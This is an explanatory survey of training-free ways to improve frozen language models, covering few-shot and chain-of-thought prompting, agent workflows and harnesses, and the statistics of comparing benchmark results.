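# Getting more from a fixed language model without training: prompting, agent workflows and their limits

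## What a frozen model is and how its gains are measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Its maker trains it by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until those probabilities fit a vast body of text. A model is frozen if its weights stay fixed while people use it or try to improve its results. Most users of commercial models work with frozen models, because they can send text and read the output, but the weights stay on the company's computers.

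Results from a frozen model still vary considerably with the text it receives, the number of answers sampled from it, and the software around it. Methods that change these things are called training-free. Since 2020 researchers and companies have produced many of them, from a few worked examples pasted above a question to programs that keep a model working on a codebase for hours. With any of these methods, an improvement on one model may disappear on the next, stronger one, and a reported improvement may be no bigger than the difference between two runs of the same system.

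### How the same weights give different text

The pieces of text are tokens, which are words or parts of words. The university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates the process with the opening "So long and thanks for". The model in the example gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one at random, weighted by these probabilities. If it picks "all", it appends the word and runs the model again on the longer text, where "the" now gets 0.77 and "your" 0.17. The process repeats, one token at a time. The probability of drawing "all" and then "the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, so in roughly two runs out of three the same model continues the same opening differently. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before each draw, either concentrating them on the likeliest tokens or spreading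 them more evenly.

The model computes P(next token | tokens so far; θ), where θ stands for the weights. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion of them. Training changes θ, while the user of a frozen model can change only the tokens so far, which is often enough to get a good answer. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species? A:" a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and then "Darwin", because its training text contained many questions followed by answers. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, a prompt changes only the context and the activations, the intermediate values the network computes to produce an output.

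A prompt is the text that someone gives the model to continue. Zero-shot prompting gives only an instruction, and few-shot prompting adds a few worked examples. Chat products also prepend a system prompt, a set of standing instructions. All of this, plus the output so far, has to fit into the context window, the maximum number of tokens that a model can process at once. Context windows hold tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, sometimes more.

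A frozen model retains nothing from one call to the next. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, treat it as a memoryless function, f(p) → a, from a prompt to an answer. The next prompt must therefore include anything the model needs from earlier calls. Software for long conversations does this by resending the history with each call until the history no longer fits. It can then delete the older part or replace it with a summary, which is called compaction when a summary is used. According to the survey *Harness Engineering for LLM Agents* (2026), the main risk of compaction is lost information, because a detail that looked unimportant at the time of the summary may matter a hundred steps later.

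### Training, and doing without it

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller and more specific set of examples, and it changes the weights. Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but it works from scores. The model produces several attempts at a problem, a checker gives each a reward (say, +1 for a correct result and −1 for a wrong one), and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Reasoning models come mostly from this kind of training. They write a long chain of thought, meaning intermediate reasoning before the answer, without being prompted to. Users previously had to prompt for it, which is one reason to be careful with old results, since a prompt may add little once training has built in the same habit.

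Some methods are hard to place in either approach. Low-rank adaptation, a cheap form of fine-tuning, leaves the original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and trains two small matrices A and B, and the model computes with W = W₀ + BA. Engineers call W₀ frozen, but the model's effective weights have changed, so this is still fine-tuning. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptation of Agentic AI*, also cover systems in which the main model stays fixed while developers train a separate tool for it, such as a search component tuned on the model's own outputs. They note that this costs less than training the model, but the fixed model's abilities still limit the result.

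Training-free methods are quick to try and easy to undo. However, their instructions and examples use tokens on every call, whereas fine-tuning does most of its extra computation up front.

### Drawing out, informing, outsourcing

A customer writes to a shop to ask what 37 brass lamps cost. The list price is 18.45 euros and orders of 25 or more get 12% off, so the right answer is 37 × 18.45 × 0.88 = 600.73 euros. A model can get this wrong in several ways, which need different kinds of fixes.

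Suppose the prompt contains the price and the discount, and the model immediately replies with a wrong total. When someone adds an instruction to write out the steps, the model first writes 682.65, then works out the discount from text that now includes that number. The instruction supplied no facts or calculator, so it drew out ability that the weights already held. Evaluators worry that their tests miss such ability, and they use the term "elicitation gap" for the difference between the performance a test recorded and the best the same model could have shown.

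If the prompt leaves out the price and the shop's price list was not in the training text, no rewording will supply it, and the best the model can do is reply that the price is missing. For the model to give the price, a person or a search program has to find the list and paste the relevant lines into the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. This gives the model new information, but it is limited by the quality of the search and the space in the context window.

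The model can also write `round(37 * 18.45 * 0.88, 2)` for a Python interpreter to run. The interpreter does the arithmetic, but the model still has to translate the customer's question into code, and running the code doesn't correct mistakes in that translation. If the model writes 0.12 instead of 0.88, the interpreter returns 81.92 without an error.

The distinction matters mostly because it affects what a gain is evidence of. If an instruction to work in steps raises a score, that is evidence about the weights. If an interpreter raises it, the gain comes from the model and the interpreter together, and the model alone may be no better than before. Further training may also remove the need for some kinds of help but not others. It can make a model work in steps unprompted, but it cannot put next month's price list into the weights. Many methods mix the three. Worked examples in a prompt,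 for instance, may both convey facts and cue a skill. Researchers can separate the effects by removing the interpreter, or by replacing the retrieved passage with an irrelevant one of equal length, and measuring how much of the gain remains.

### A prompt, a workflow and an agent on the same errand

Answering the customer's email can take one model call or many. The table traces three ways of doing it.

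| Step | Single prompt | Workflow | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model reads the email and the price list and writes the reply | Model extracts the item and the quantity from the email | Model reads the email and requests a file search for "price list" |
| 2 | | Ordinary code looks up price and discount and computes 600.73 | Search returns lists for 2025 and 2026; model opens the newer one |
| 3 | | Model writes a reply around that figure | Model writes a line of Python; interpreter returns 600.73 |
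| 4 | | Code checks that the reply contains 600.73 | Model writes the reply and ends the loop |

A workflow is a sequence or graph of model and tool calls that a designer fixes in advance. An agent is a model in a loop that chooses an action, receives the result and continues. Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang made much the same distinction in *Building effective agents*, Anthropic's December 2024 guide for developers. With two price lists in the lamp example, the workflow uses whichever file its code points to. The agent can pick the right year, but it can also pick the wrong one and carry the mistake through every later step. Schluntz and Zhang advise developers to start with the simplest design that works, because agents cost more and their errors can compound.

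The check in the workflow's last step is a verifier, which is any test, program or model that judges whether an answer is right.

The harness is all the software around the model, including its instructions, tools, memory and control loop. An older word for it is "scaffold". According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, the formula "agent = model + harness" became popular in early 2026 through a series by Trivedy, an engineer at the agent software company LangChain. The term causes confusion because a harness in machine learning was traditionally a suite for running tests, as *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) points out. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the "agent harness" from the "evaluation harness", and "harness" on its own now mostly means the agent harness.

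### Comparing like with like

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The score should depend on what happened, not on the model's account of it. In Anthropic's example, an agent's final message may be that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

The usual score is the share of tasks solved with one attempt each. Coverage, or pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. For a task that a model solves 75% of the time, three independent attempts give a coverage of 1 − 0.25³, or 98%, while the chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or 42%. Which number matters depends on the use, and high coverage helps only with a verifier good enough to pick the right answer from the samples.

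Gains can be reported in percentage points or in relative terms, and the two are easy to mix up. A rise from 40% to 50% is 10 percentage points, or 25% in relative terms. A rise from 90% to 95% is only 5 points, or under 6% in relative terms, but it halves the number of failures.

Researchers can credit a gain to a method only if the model version, tasks, reasoning-effort setting, time limit and internet access all stay the same. If the harness and the model change together, nobody can tell which one caused the gain. To separate the two effects, *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compares runs that share a model but differ in harness with runs that share a harness but differ in model.

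The methods being compared should also have similar budgets. A method that samples ten answers and returns the most common one uses about ten times the tokens of a single call, so it should be compared with the plain model given ten times the budget, spent in some other sensible way. Even token counts can mislead, because providers charge different rates for fresh input, input cached from an earlier call, and output. Liu and Han therefore count each kind separately and multiply by its list price. Some evaluators also convert a gain into the extra training compute that would have produced the same improvement, called the compute-equivalent gain.

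The more changes someone tries, the more likely it is that a useless one will look like a success by chance. If twenty useless changes are tested independently and each has a 5% chance of looking like a success, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The remedy is to choose the prompt or harness on one set of tasks and report its score on another.

### How far chance can reach on 45 tasks

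A benchmark score depends partly on luck, both in which tasks the benchmark happens to include and in the model's random draws, which vary from run to run. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the variance of a score as the sum of these two parts. Adding tasks reduces both parts, while having the model answer each question several times reduces only the part from the random draws. In his example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Two answers per question then cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

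Suppose a benchmark has 45 tasks, each worth 2.2 points. Harness A solves 18 of them (40.0%) and harness B solves 20 (44.4%), which might be announced as a gain of 4.4 points, or a relative gain of 11%. Miller's formula for the standard error of a pass rate p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 7.3 points for harness A. A 95% confidence interval, built by a procedure that should capture the true value 95 times in 100, extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. A's interval therefore runs from about 26% to 54%, and B's score is well within it.

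That formula is unreliable with so few tasks. If a harness solved all 45, it would give a standard error of zero, wrongly implying no uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends other intervals, including the Wilson interval, for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred tasks. The Wilson interval for 45 out of 45 runs from 92% to 100%. For harness A it runs from 27% to 55%, so the choice of formula makes little difference there.

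Computing a separate interval for each harness also wastes information, because both harnesses faced the same tasks. It is better to look only at the tasks where they disagree. Suppose there are six, of which B alone solved four and A alone solved two. If the harnesses were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and six tosses split 4–2 or more unevenly 69% of the time, so this result is consistent with chance. A split of 5–1 or more unevenly would occur 22% of the time. Only a 6–0 split, a gap of 13 points, is rare enough (3%) to pass the customary 5% threshold. Liu and Han calculate that, for coding agents, a 13-point difference on 45 tasks is detected only about half the time, and that detecting a 5-point difference 80% of the time takes about 445 tasks.

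The most direct check is a rerun, which repeats a test with the same model, harness, tasks and settings. Liu and Han use reruns as their baseline and count flips, which are tasks that pass in one run and fail in the other. A task with success probability p flips between two runs with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 50% at p = 0.5 and still 18% at p = 0.9. Flips go in both directions and partly cancel, so a score can hold steady while many individual results change. If a new harness changes the score no more than rerunning the old one does, there is no good reason to credit the new harness (the measured noise of coding agents is covered with the SWE-bench results). In *evalci*, a software library for such comparisons, Chandrahas (2026) gives an example of how a result should be reported: a difference of 3.1 points, a 95% interval from 1.2 to 5.0, and the number of test items, 1,319.

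The ten cases that follow run from GPT-3's worked examples in 2020 to the agent software of late 2026. They cover the ways to intervene without changing the weights: rewording a prompt, changing the number of samples, altering the memory and tools in a harness, dividing work among several agents, and searching automatically over all of these. The selection favours long tasks, where small errors can accumulate, and methods old enough that their gains on early models can be compared with their effects on later ones. The last case concerns evaluators, who need to know how much better a model might do when someone else uses it.

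## Examples and wording in the prompt, from GPT-3 onward

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. At that time, researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it on thousands of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) left the weights unchanged and specified the task entirely in the prompt. They compared prompts with no worked examples (zero-shot), one example (one-shot), and as many as would fit in the 2,048-token context window (few-shot), typically 10 to 100. They drew the few-shot examples at random from the task's training set.

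A complete few-shot prompt can be very short. This one sorts reviews of lamps:

```
Review: Arrived early and looks lovely on my desk.
Label: positive

Review: The switch broke within a week.
Label: negative

Review: Warm light, solid base, easy to put together.
Label: positive

Review: The shade was dented and nobody answered my emails.
Label:
```

The model continues the text after the last "Label:", and a good one writes "negative". The prompt has no instruction, so the three finished examples have to show that the answer is one word, either "positive" or "negative", and that it depends on the reviewer's opinion. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning.

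GPT-3's scores, in percent correct, show how much the benefit varied:

| Test | Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions | Short factual questions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Natural Questions | Detailed factual questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| LAMBADA | Supplying a passage's last word | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the right ending | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 |

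GPT-3's few-shot score on WebQuestions came close to a fine-tuned model's 44.7%. The examples in the prompt had different questions and answers from the ones being tested, so GPT-3's weights must already have held many of the facts it failed to produce without examples. Brown and colleagues suspected that the questions, or the style of the answers, were unlike GPT-3's training text.

LAMBADA shows the mechanism more clearly. Without examples, nothing in the prompt indicates that the next word must end the passage, so the model spreads probability over words that would merely continue it. The few-shot prompt presented each passage with a blank at the end and a single word after an arrow. That format raised GPT-3's score by 10 points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20. With only one example, it did worse than the zero-shot prompt at every size. In 2020, the benefit of examples generally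 grew with model size. Across the eight models Brown and colleagues trained, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, the few-shot average on 42 benchmarks rose faster with size than the zero-shot average.

### Locating a task or learning a new one

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned tasks from the examples or recognised tasks it had met in training. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, worked out the second possibility. Training documents stay on a subject, so a model that predicts them well has to infer what kind of document it is reading. A few-shot prompt looks like a document with one hidden concept behind all its examples, and the model's prediction averages over the candidates:

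P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

Suppose a model starts with a 10% probability that the lamp prompt is a list of reviews sorted by opinion, and that each finished example is five times as likely under that concept as under the alternatives. One example raises the probability to 36%, two raise it to 74% and three to 93%, which leaves little for further examples to add. Xie and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic text and found that they reproduced several behaviors of large models, including sensitivity to the order of the examples and cases where zero-shot prompts did better.

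Bayesian inference may be only an approximate description of what the networks compute. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the examples carries no information. Roughly, this property means that if a model extends the list with examples it generates, its predictions should not drift on average.

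If examples mainly identify a task, their labels need not be right. Min, Lyu and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) on 26 datasets with six language models of up to 175 billion weights, each with two ways of scoring answers. They put 16 examples in the prompt and replaced every label with a random one from the allowed set. For nearly all models, scores fell by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. In a task with two labels, half the random ones are still correct, so Min and colleagues also tried labels that were always wrong. With these, three of the four combinations of model and task type kept at least 92% of the benefit of examples, and the fourth lost nearly 10 points.

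Other changes hurt more. Replacing the example texts with sentences from an unrelated source lowered most models' scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label directly. For the lamp prompt, this would mean that the model needs to see reviews and the words "positive" and "negative", but that it hardly matters which label goes with which review.

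Stronger models tested a year later behaved differently. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in the examples, so that favourable reviews were labelled "negative", and scored the answers against the true labels. A model that ignores the examples' labels keeps its score, while one that follows them falls below 50%, the score for random guessing. GPT-3 fell to about 50% at worst. OpenAI's later text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it applied the reversed rule to most of the test items. The averages cover 100 items from each of six datasets and have a standard error of about 2 points, so chance cannot explain the drop.

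Wei and colleagues also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", so the model had to work out from the prompt which label meant what and couldn't rely on recognizing a familiar task. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM scored about as well as guessing at 8 and 62 billion weights, and well above it at 540 billion. Versions of PaLM fine-tuned to follow instructions did better with "foo" and "bar", but their accuracy never fell below chance when the labels were reversed. The fine-tuning apparently made new labels easier to learn and the usual meanings of words harder to override.

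The two studies are fairly consistent, because GPT-3, the largest model that Min and colleagues tested, behaved like a small model in the later experiments too. Even for smaller models, though, labels do matter. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) averaged 100 runs per experiment on LLaMA and Falcon models and found that reversed labels usually made predictions significantly worse. Following labels closely also has a drawback. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) shows that as the share of reversed labels rose, performance fell more in larger models than in smaller ones, so a few mislabelled examples that would have had little effect on GPT-3 can mislead its successors.

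### Hundreds and thousands of examples

Tasks with many labels can benefit from far more than the dozen examples that would be enough to locate a task. A shop that sorts its email into eighty categories needs eighty examples to show each category once. Longer context windows made this possible. Min and colleagues had found little improvement beyond eight examples, but Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found that on many datasets with large sets of labels, scores kept rising with thousands of examples. The order of the examples mattered less than in short prompts, although grouping all examples of one label together lowered scores. Selecting the examples most similar to each question, as Medprompt does, helped most when the prompt held few examples. Fine-tuning needed more data to match the long prompts but could surpass them with enough.

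Other kinds of tasks gain less. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) tested eleven open-weight models with prompts of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens. Classification improved steadily in all of them, summarization improved more slowly as examples were added, and results on other tasks varied. The benefit also depends on the model. In *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025), 16 examples raised GPT-4o's score from 52% to 74% on specialist questions about images of materials, but the same approach lowered the score of Qwen2.5-VL-32B.

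### What a prompt can do to fixed weights

All of these are measurements on particular models. A separate line of work asks what any prompt could achieve while the weights stay fixed.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that process text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads. For every position in the text, a head gives each earlier position a share of its attention. The shares add up to 1, and the head outputs the average of the values at those positions, weighted by the shares. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) analysed prefix-tuning, a method that trains a set of vectors and inserts them before the input at every layer, without changing the model's own weights. Such a prefix can imitate any text prompt placed before the input, so its limits apply to those prompts too.

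For a prefix of length one, if position i gives the prefix a share pᵢ, its share for any other position j becomes

A′ᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ × (1 − pᵢ)

where Aᵢⱼ is the share without the prefix. Say a head gives "brass" 60% and "lamp" 20%, and a prefix takes half of the total. The shares fall to 30% and 10%, but "brass" still gets three times as much as "lamp". The head's output shifts towards a vector that depends on the prefix alone. Fine-tuning can change the ratio itself.

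Petrov and colleagues demonstrated the consequences on very small transformers, where trained prefixes could select and combine skills the network already had but could not supply a missing one. One network learned to sort digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but a trained prefix scored 0% on that task. Another network, trained equally on four tasks with no indication of which was wanted, scored about 25% on each. A prefix trained for any one of them raised accuracy on that task to at least 90%. In a third experiment, a prefix reached 93% on a new task that combined two trained skills, sorting and adding one, but only 1% on a counting task that needed a new skill. Low-rank adaptation with the same number of trainable values reached 92% on the counting task.

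It is uncertain how far this carries over to large models. The formula holds within a single layer, but a prefix in one layer can alter attention in the next. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) measured substantial changes in the attention patterns of real language models and attributed the weak results of prefix-tuning to something else. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that prompts can do a lot if training has supplied general skills such as basic algorithms. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar limit using a Bayesian account, in which a prompt is evidence that shifts a predictor among the possibilities its training prepared it for. It concludes that for some target tasks no prompt is good enough and the weights must be changed.

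One theorem seems to suggest the opposite. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that a single transformer of fixed size can compute any computable function given the right prompt. The proof builds the transformer by hand. The prompt encodes a program for a simple machine with two tapes, using instructions such as "move left", "write 1" and "jump if the cell is 0". The transformer executes the program one step at a time and records each step in its chain of thought, from which it can reconstruct the state of the tapes. A computation that needs t steps on a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, takes on the order of t log t steps this way. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and a chain of thought as long as the computation requires.

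The two results are compatible because they are about different weights. Qiu and colleagues show that weights exist for which every computable function has a prompt. Petrov and colleagues start from the weights that training produced and show that some tasks may then have no adequate prefix. They later proved a universality result, but it also depends on specially chosen weights. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) criticizes earlier universality proofs for the same dependence.

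Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show further limits on ordinary text prompts in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*. There are far fewer short prompts than long answers, so for any model, some long answers cannot be produced by any short prompt. A prompt vastly longer than the answer can also outweigh the question, so that the model gives the same answer to different questions of equal length. The theorem about long prompts covers answers longer than their questions, so it does not conflict with the gains from thousands of examples in classification, where the answer is a single label.

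Yu and colleagues also prove that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Automatic searches can still find good prompts. But making sure that a prompt's score will hold on new questions takes a number of test questions that grows in proportion to the prompt's length.

### Politeness, personas, tips and threats

Earlier models were sensitive to changes in a prompt that should make no difference. Reordering the same examples could shift accuracy by more than 40%, and changing only the formatting of a few-shot prompt could shift it by as much as 76 points. This sensitivity encouraged people to pass around many phrases that were supposed to improve results.

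In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, the first of the Wharton School's Prompting Science Reports, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions. They asked each question 100 times per wording. One version began with "Please answer the following question" and another with "I order you to answer the following question". Choosing one over the other changed GPT-4o's accuracy on individual questions by up to 60 percentage points, in either direction, but the differences balanced out over the whole set.

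With 100 runs per wording, the standard error of such a difference is at most 7 points, so the largest swings are real even though the researchers picked out the most extreme questions. The swings are large partly because the runs used a temperature of 0, at which the software always takes the most likely token, so a slight change in probabilities can flip the answer in most runs at once. Someone who tries two phrasings on a handful of questions could easily become confident in a rule about politeness that doesn't hold for other questions.

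Two other choices affected scores more consistently. Removing the instruction on how to format the answer lowered scores, and the definition of success had an even larger effect. GPT-4o did best when a question counted as passed with 51 correct runs out of 100, but when all 100 runs had to be correct, most conditions barely beat random guessing.

The third report, *I'll pay you or I'll kill you* (2025), covers tips and threats. The tips ranged from $1,000 to $1 trillion, according to Ukranews' *ChatGPT is no longer afraid of your threats*. Neither tips nor threats meaningfully changed overall scores on difficult academic benchmarks. Scores on single questions again varied widely, and Meincke and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which prompt would help on which question.

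The evidence from agents is weaker. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) varied the instructions to a GPT-4.1 agent that searched physics data for anomalies. The results seemed better when the prompt called the model the "best physics AI" or warned that the survival of humanity was at stake. However, those prompts also gave the agent more context, and each of the main prompts had at most 16 successful runs. The apparent improvement may therefore have come from the extra context or from chance, rather than from the flattery or the warning.

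The fourth Wharton report is about personas, another popular prompting technique. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (Loweimi, Daneshvar and colleagues, 2026) summarises a larger, independent study of 162 personas on 2,410 factual questions with four families of models. Adding a persona to the system prompt did not improve accuracy over having none, and the effect of any particular persona was largely unpredictable. A persona can still change the tone and emphasis of an answer. For a review of a business plan, Loweimi and colleagues recommend listing what a finance chief would check, such as cash, downside risk and cost, because the job title alone leaves these unspecified.

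### Whether examples still help strong models

Since 2020, the benefit of examples has shrunk on many tasks and sometimes reversed. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested reasoning from statements that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". Examples added 29 points for Llama 2 Chat 7B, 25 for Claude 3 Haiku and 16 for an early version of GPT-4o. They did little for models that already scored high, and Claude 3 Opus lost 7 points. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), strong models given eight worked solutions mostly scored about the same as with the zero-shot prompt, or lower. The paper attributes this to examples mainly aligning the format of the output. A model that follows instructions well can get the format from one sentence, so this part of the gain GPT-3 got from examples has largely disappeared.

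Examples can also lower accuracy, even for reasoning models. The reasoning puzzles in *Absurd World* (May 2026) change the rules of everyday situations. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model from 2025, solved all of them without examples but only 88% to 98% with examples, depending on the rules. Under one set of rules, adding examples lowered Claude 3.5 Haiku's score from 89% to 67%. Qwen 2.5 72B scored at least 97% with or without them. These models are all well behind those of late 2026, so the result is best treated as a reason to test the prompt without examples as a baseline.

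Agent tasks are the main exception. In *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025), removing the examples cut GPT-4o's score on one task from 89% to 5%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 84% to 11%. Reasoning models depended less on the examples, but their scores also fell on tasks modelled on real-world problems. An agent often has to use commands and conventions peculiar to its environment, and if the instructions leave these out, the model may be able to learn them only from an example.

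## Chain-of-thought prompting on mathematics and other tasks

GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school word problems, with about 1,300 questions in its test set. In early 2022, Google's largest model, PaLM 540B, solved 17.9% of them with ordinary few-shot prompting, using eight examples that each gave a question followed by its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote out the reasoning before the answer in each example, and PaLM's score rose to 56.9%. The previous best, 55%, came from a fine-tuned GPT-3 with a trained verifier that chose among its answers.

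One problem in the paper concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the example in the prompt gives only an answer, the model replies 27. When the same example includes its steps (5 tennis balls and two cans of 3 make 5 + 6 = 11), the model writes that 23 − 20 = 3, then that 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9. The text already contains the sum before the model gives its final answer, so the model only has to copy the result.

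The benefit depended heavily on the size of the model. These are GSM8K scores in percent, each with eight examples:

| Model | Weights (billions) | Examples with answers only | Examples with steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| LaMDA | 137 | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| text-curie-001 | about 7 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | about 175 | 15.6 | 46.9 |

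The smaller models wrote fluent steps that made no sense, and often did worse than when they answered directly. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for written steps to help at around 100 billion weights, although they already tripled PaLM's score at 62 billion. The benefit also depended on how many operations a problem took. PaLM 540B scored 94.1% on single-operation problems with or without written steps, but on MultiArith, where problems take several operations, written steps raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%.

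A few months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that the examples were optional. They put the sentence "Let's think step by step" at the start of the model's answer and let it continue. A second call sent back the question and the reasoning, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", to get a number that a program could score. This raised text-davinci-002's score on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%, and PaLM 540B's from 12.5% to 43.0%. With text-davinci-002, eight examples with steps did better, at 48.7%, but eight examples without steps reached 15.6%. The standard error of a score on this many questions is about 1.4 points at most, so chance cannot explain gains of about 30 points.

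Some of the other gains that Kojima and colleagues measured came from the format of the answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the sentence seemed to raise the score from 12.7% to 54.8%, but 12.7% is far worse than guessing. When the second call ended in a plain "The answer is", the model scored 54.3% without the reasoning and 52.3% with it. On GSM8K, the gain was almost the same with either closing phrase. On CommonsenseQA, which asks about everyday situations, the sentence lowered accuracy with either phrase.

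### Why writing the steps helps

Wei and colleagues tested several explanations for why writing out steps helps, using LaMDA 137B, which scored 6.5% on GSM8K without steps and 14.3% with them. To test whether the extra tokens helped by giving the model more computation, they had it write a row of dots before the answer, as long as the equation the problem needed, and it scored 6.4%. To test whether the reasoning in the examples helped the model use relevant knowledge it already had, they moved the reasoning to after the answer, and it scored 6.1%. When the model wrote only an equation, it scored 5.4%, although this did help on problems with one or two steps.

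One of LaMDA's mistakes suggests why an equation alone is not enough. In the problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the second 20 minutes. Asked for an equation, the model wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6, which takes 25% of the 20 minutes instead of 25% of the 4 points. The expression equals 9, not 6, and 9 happens to be the right answer. When the model reasoned in words, it first worked out that 25% more than 4 is 5, then added 4 and 5 to get 9.

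The main theoretical explanation is that writing out intermediate steps lets a transformer do more computation in sequence. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each token passes through all of them once. Each layer processes all positions in parallel, so a longer question gets more parallel computation but no more sequential computation. If a model with 100 layers answers immediately, the first token of its answer comes after 100 sequential stages, however many steps the problem takes. Each token the model writes becomes input for the next, which can build on it through another 100 stages, so a 50-token solution allows up to 5,000.

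In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved theorems about two tasks: evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They used whole numbers modulo a prime to keep the vocabulary finite. They showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers that must answer immediately will get some problems wrong once the input is long enough, even if its width grows as any polynomial in the input length. If it writes out one operation at a time, five layers and a constant width are enough for arithmetic expressions of any given length, and four layers are enough for equations. Both tasks require only a modest amount of calculation, but some parts cannot start until others have finished.

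The negative result assumes that the network stores its internal numbers with precision that grows only as the logarithm of the input length. It also relies on the unproved but widely believed assumption that circuits of constant depth cannot do everything that circuits of logarithmic depth can (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹).

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the benefit grows with the number of steps:

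- If the number of steps grows as the logarithm of the input length (say, ten steps for a thousand tokens), the model gains little. They know of no concrete problem that so few steps would help with.
- If it grows in proportion to the input, the model can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads one symbol at a time and keeps track of a fixed number of states. An example is following five cups while someone shuffles them. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), tracking rearrangements of five objects is probably beyond a transformer that answers immediately, if the sequence is long enough.
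- If it can grow as any polynomial in the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

The model's gains in the last two cases depend on an idealised network, in which each attention head splits its attention equally among the positions it selects and no position attends to itself. The step that rescales the network's internal values must also be able to act on part of them at a time. The upper limits hold without these conditions.

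The theory also explains the result with dots. Depth grows only if each new token depends on the computation before it. A row of dots is the same whatever the model has worked out so far, so it carries no intermediate results forward. Written words may not be essential, though. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes networks that run their internal states through the same layers repeatedly without writing anything. Given as many repetitions as a chain of thought has steps, such a network can carry out any deterministic computation that the chain can.

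Like the proof by Qiu and colleagues that prompting is Turing-complete, these theorems are about weights that could exist, which may differ from the weights that training produces. Feng and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a million examples per task. Networks trained to write out their steps needed only three layers to score nearly perfectly on both mathematical tasks and two further problems. Those trained to answer directly mostly stayed below 60%, even with more layers. Training can therefore find such weights when it has plenty of worked solutions. Feng and colleagues leave open why a single sentence in a prompt gets a model trained on general text to write out its steps.

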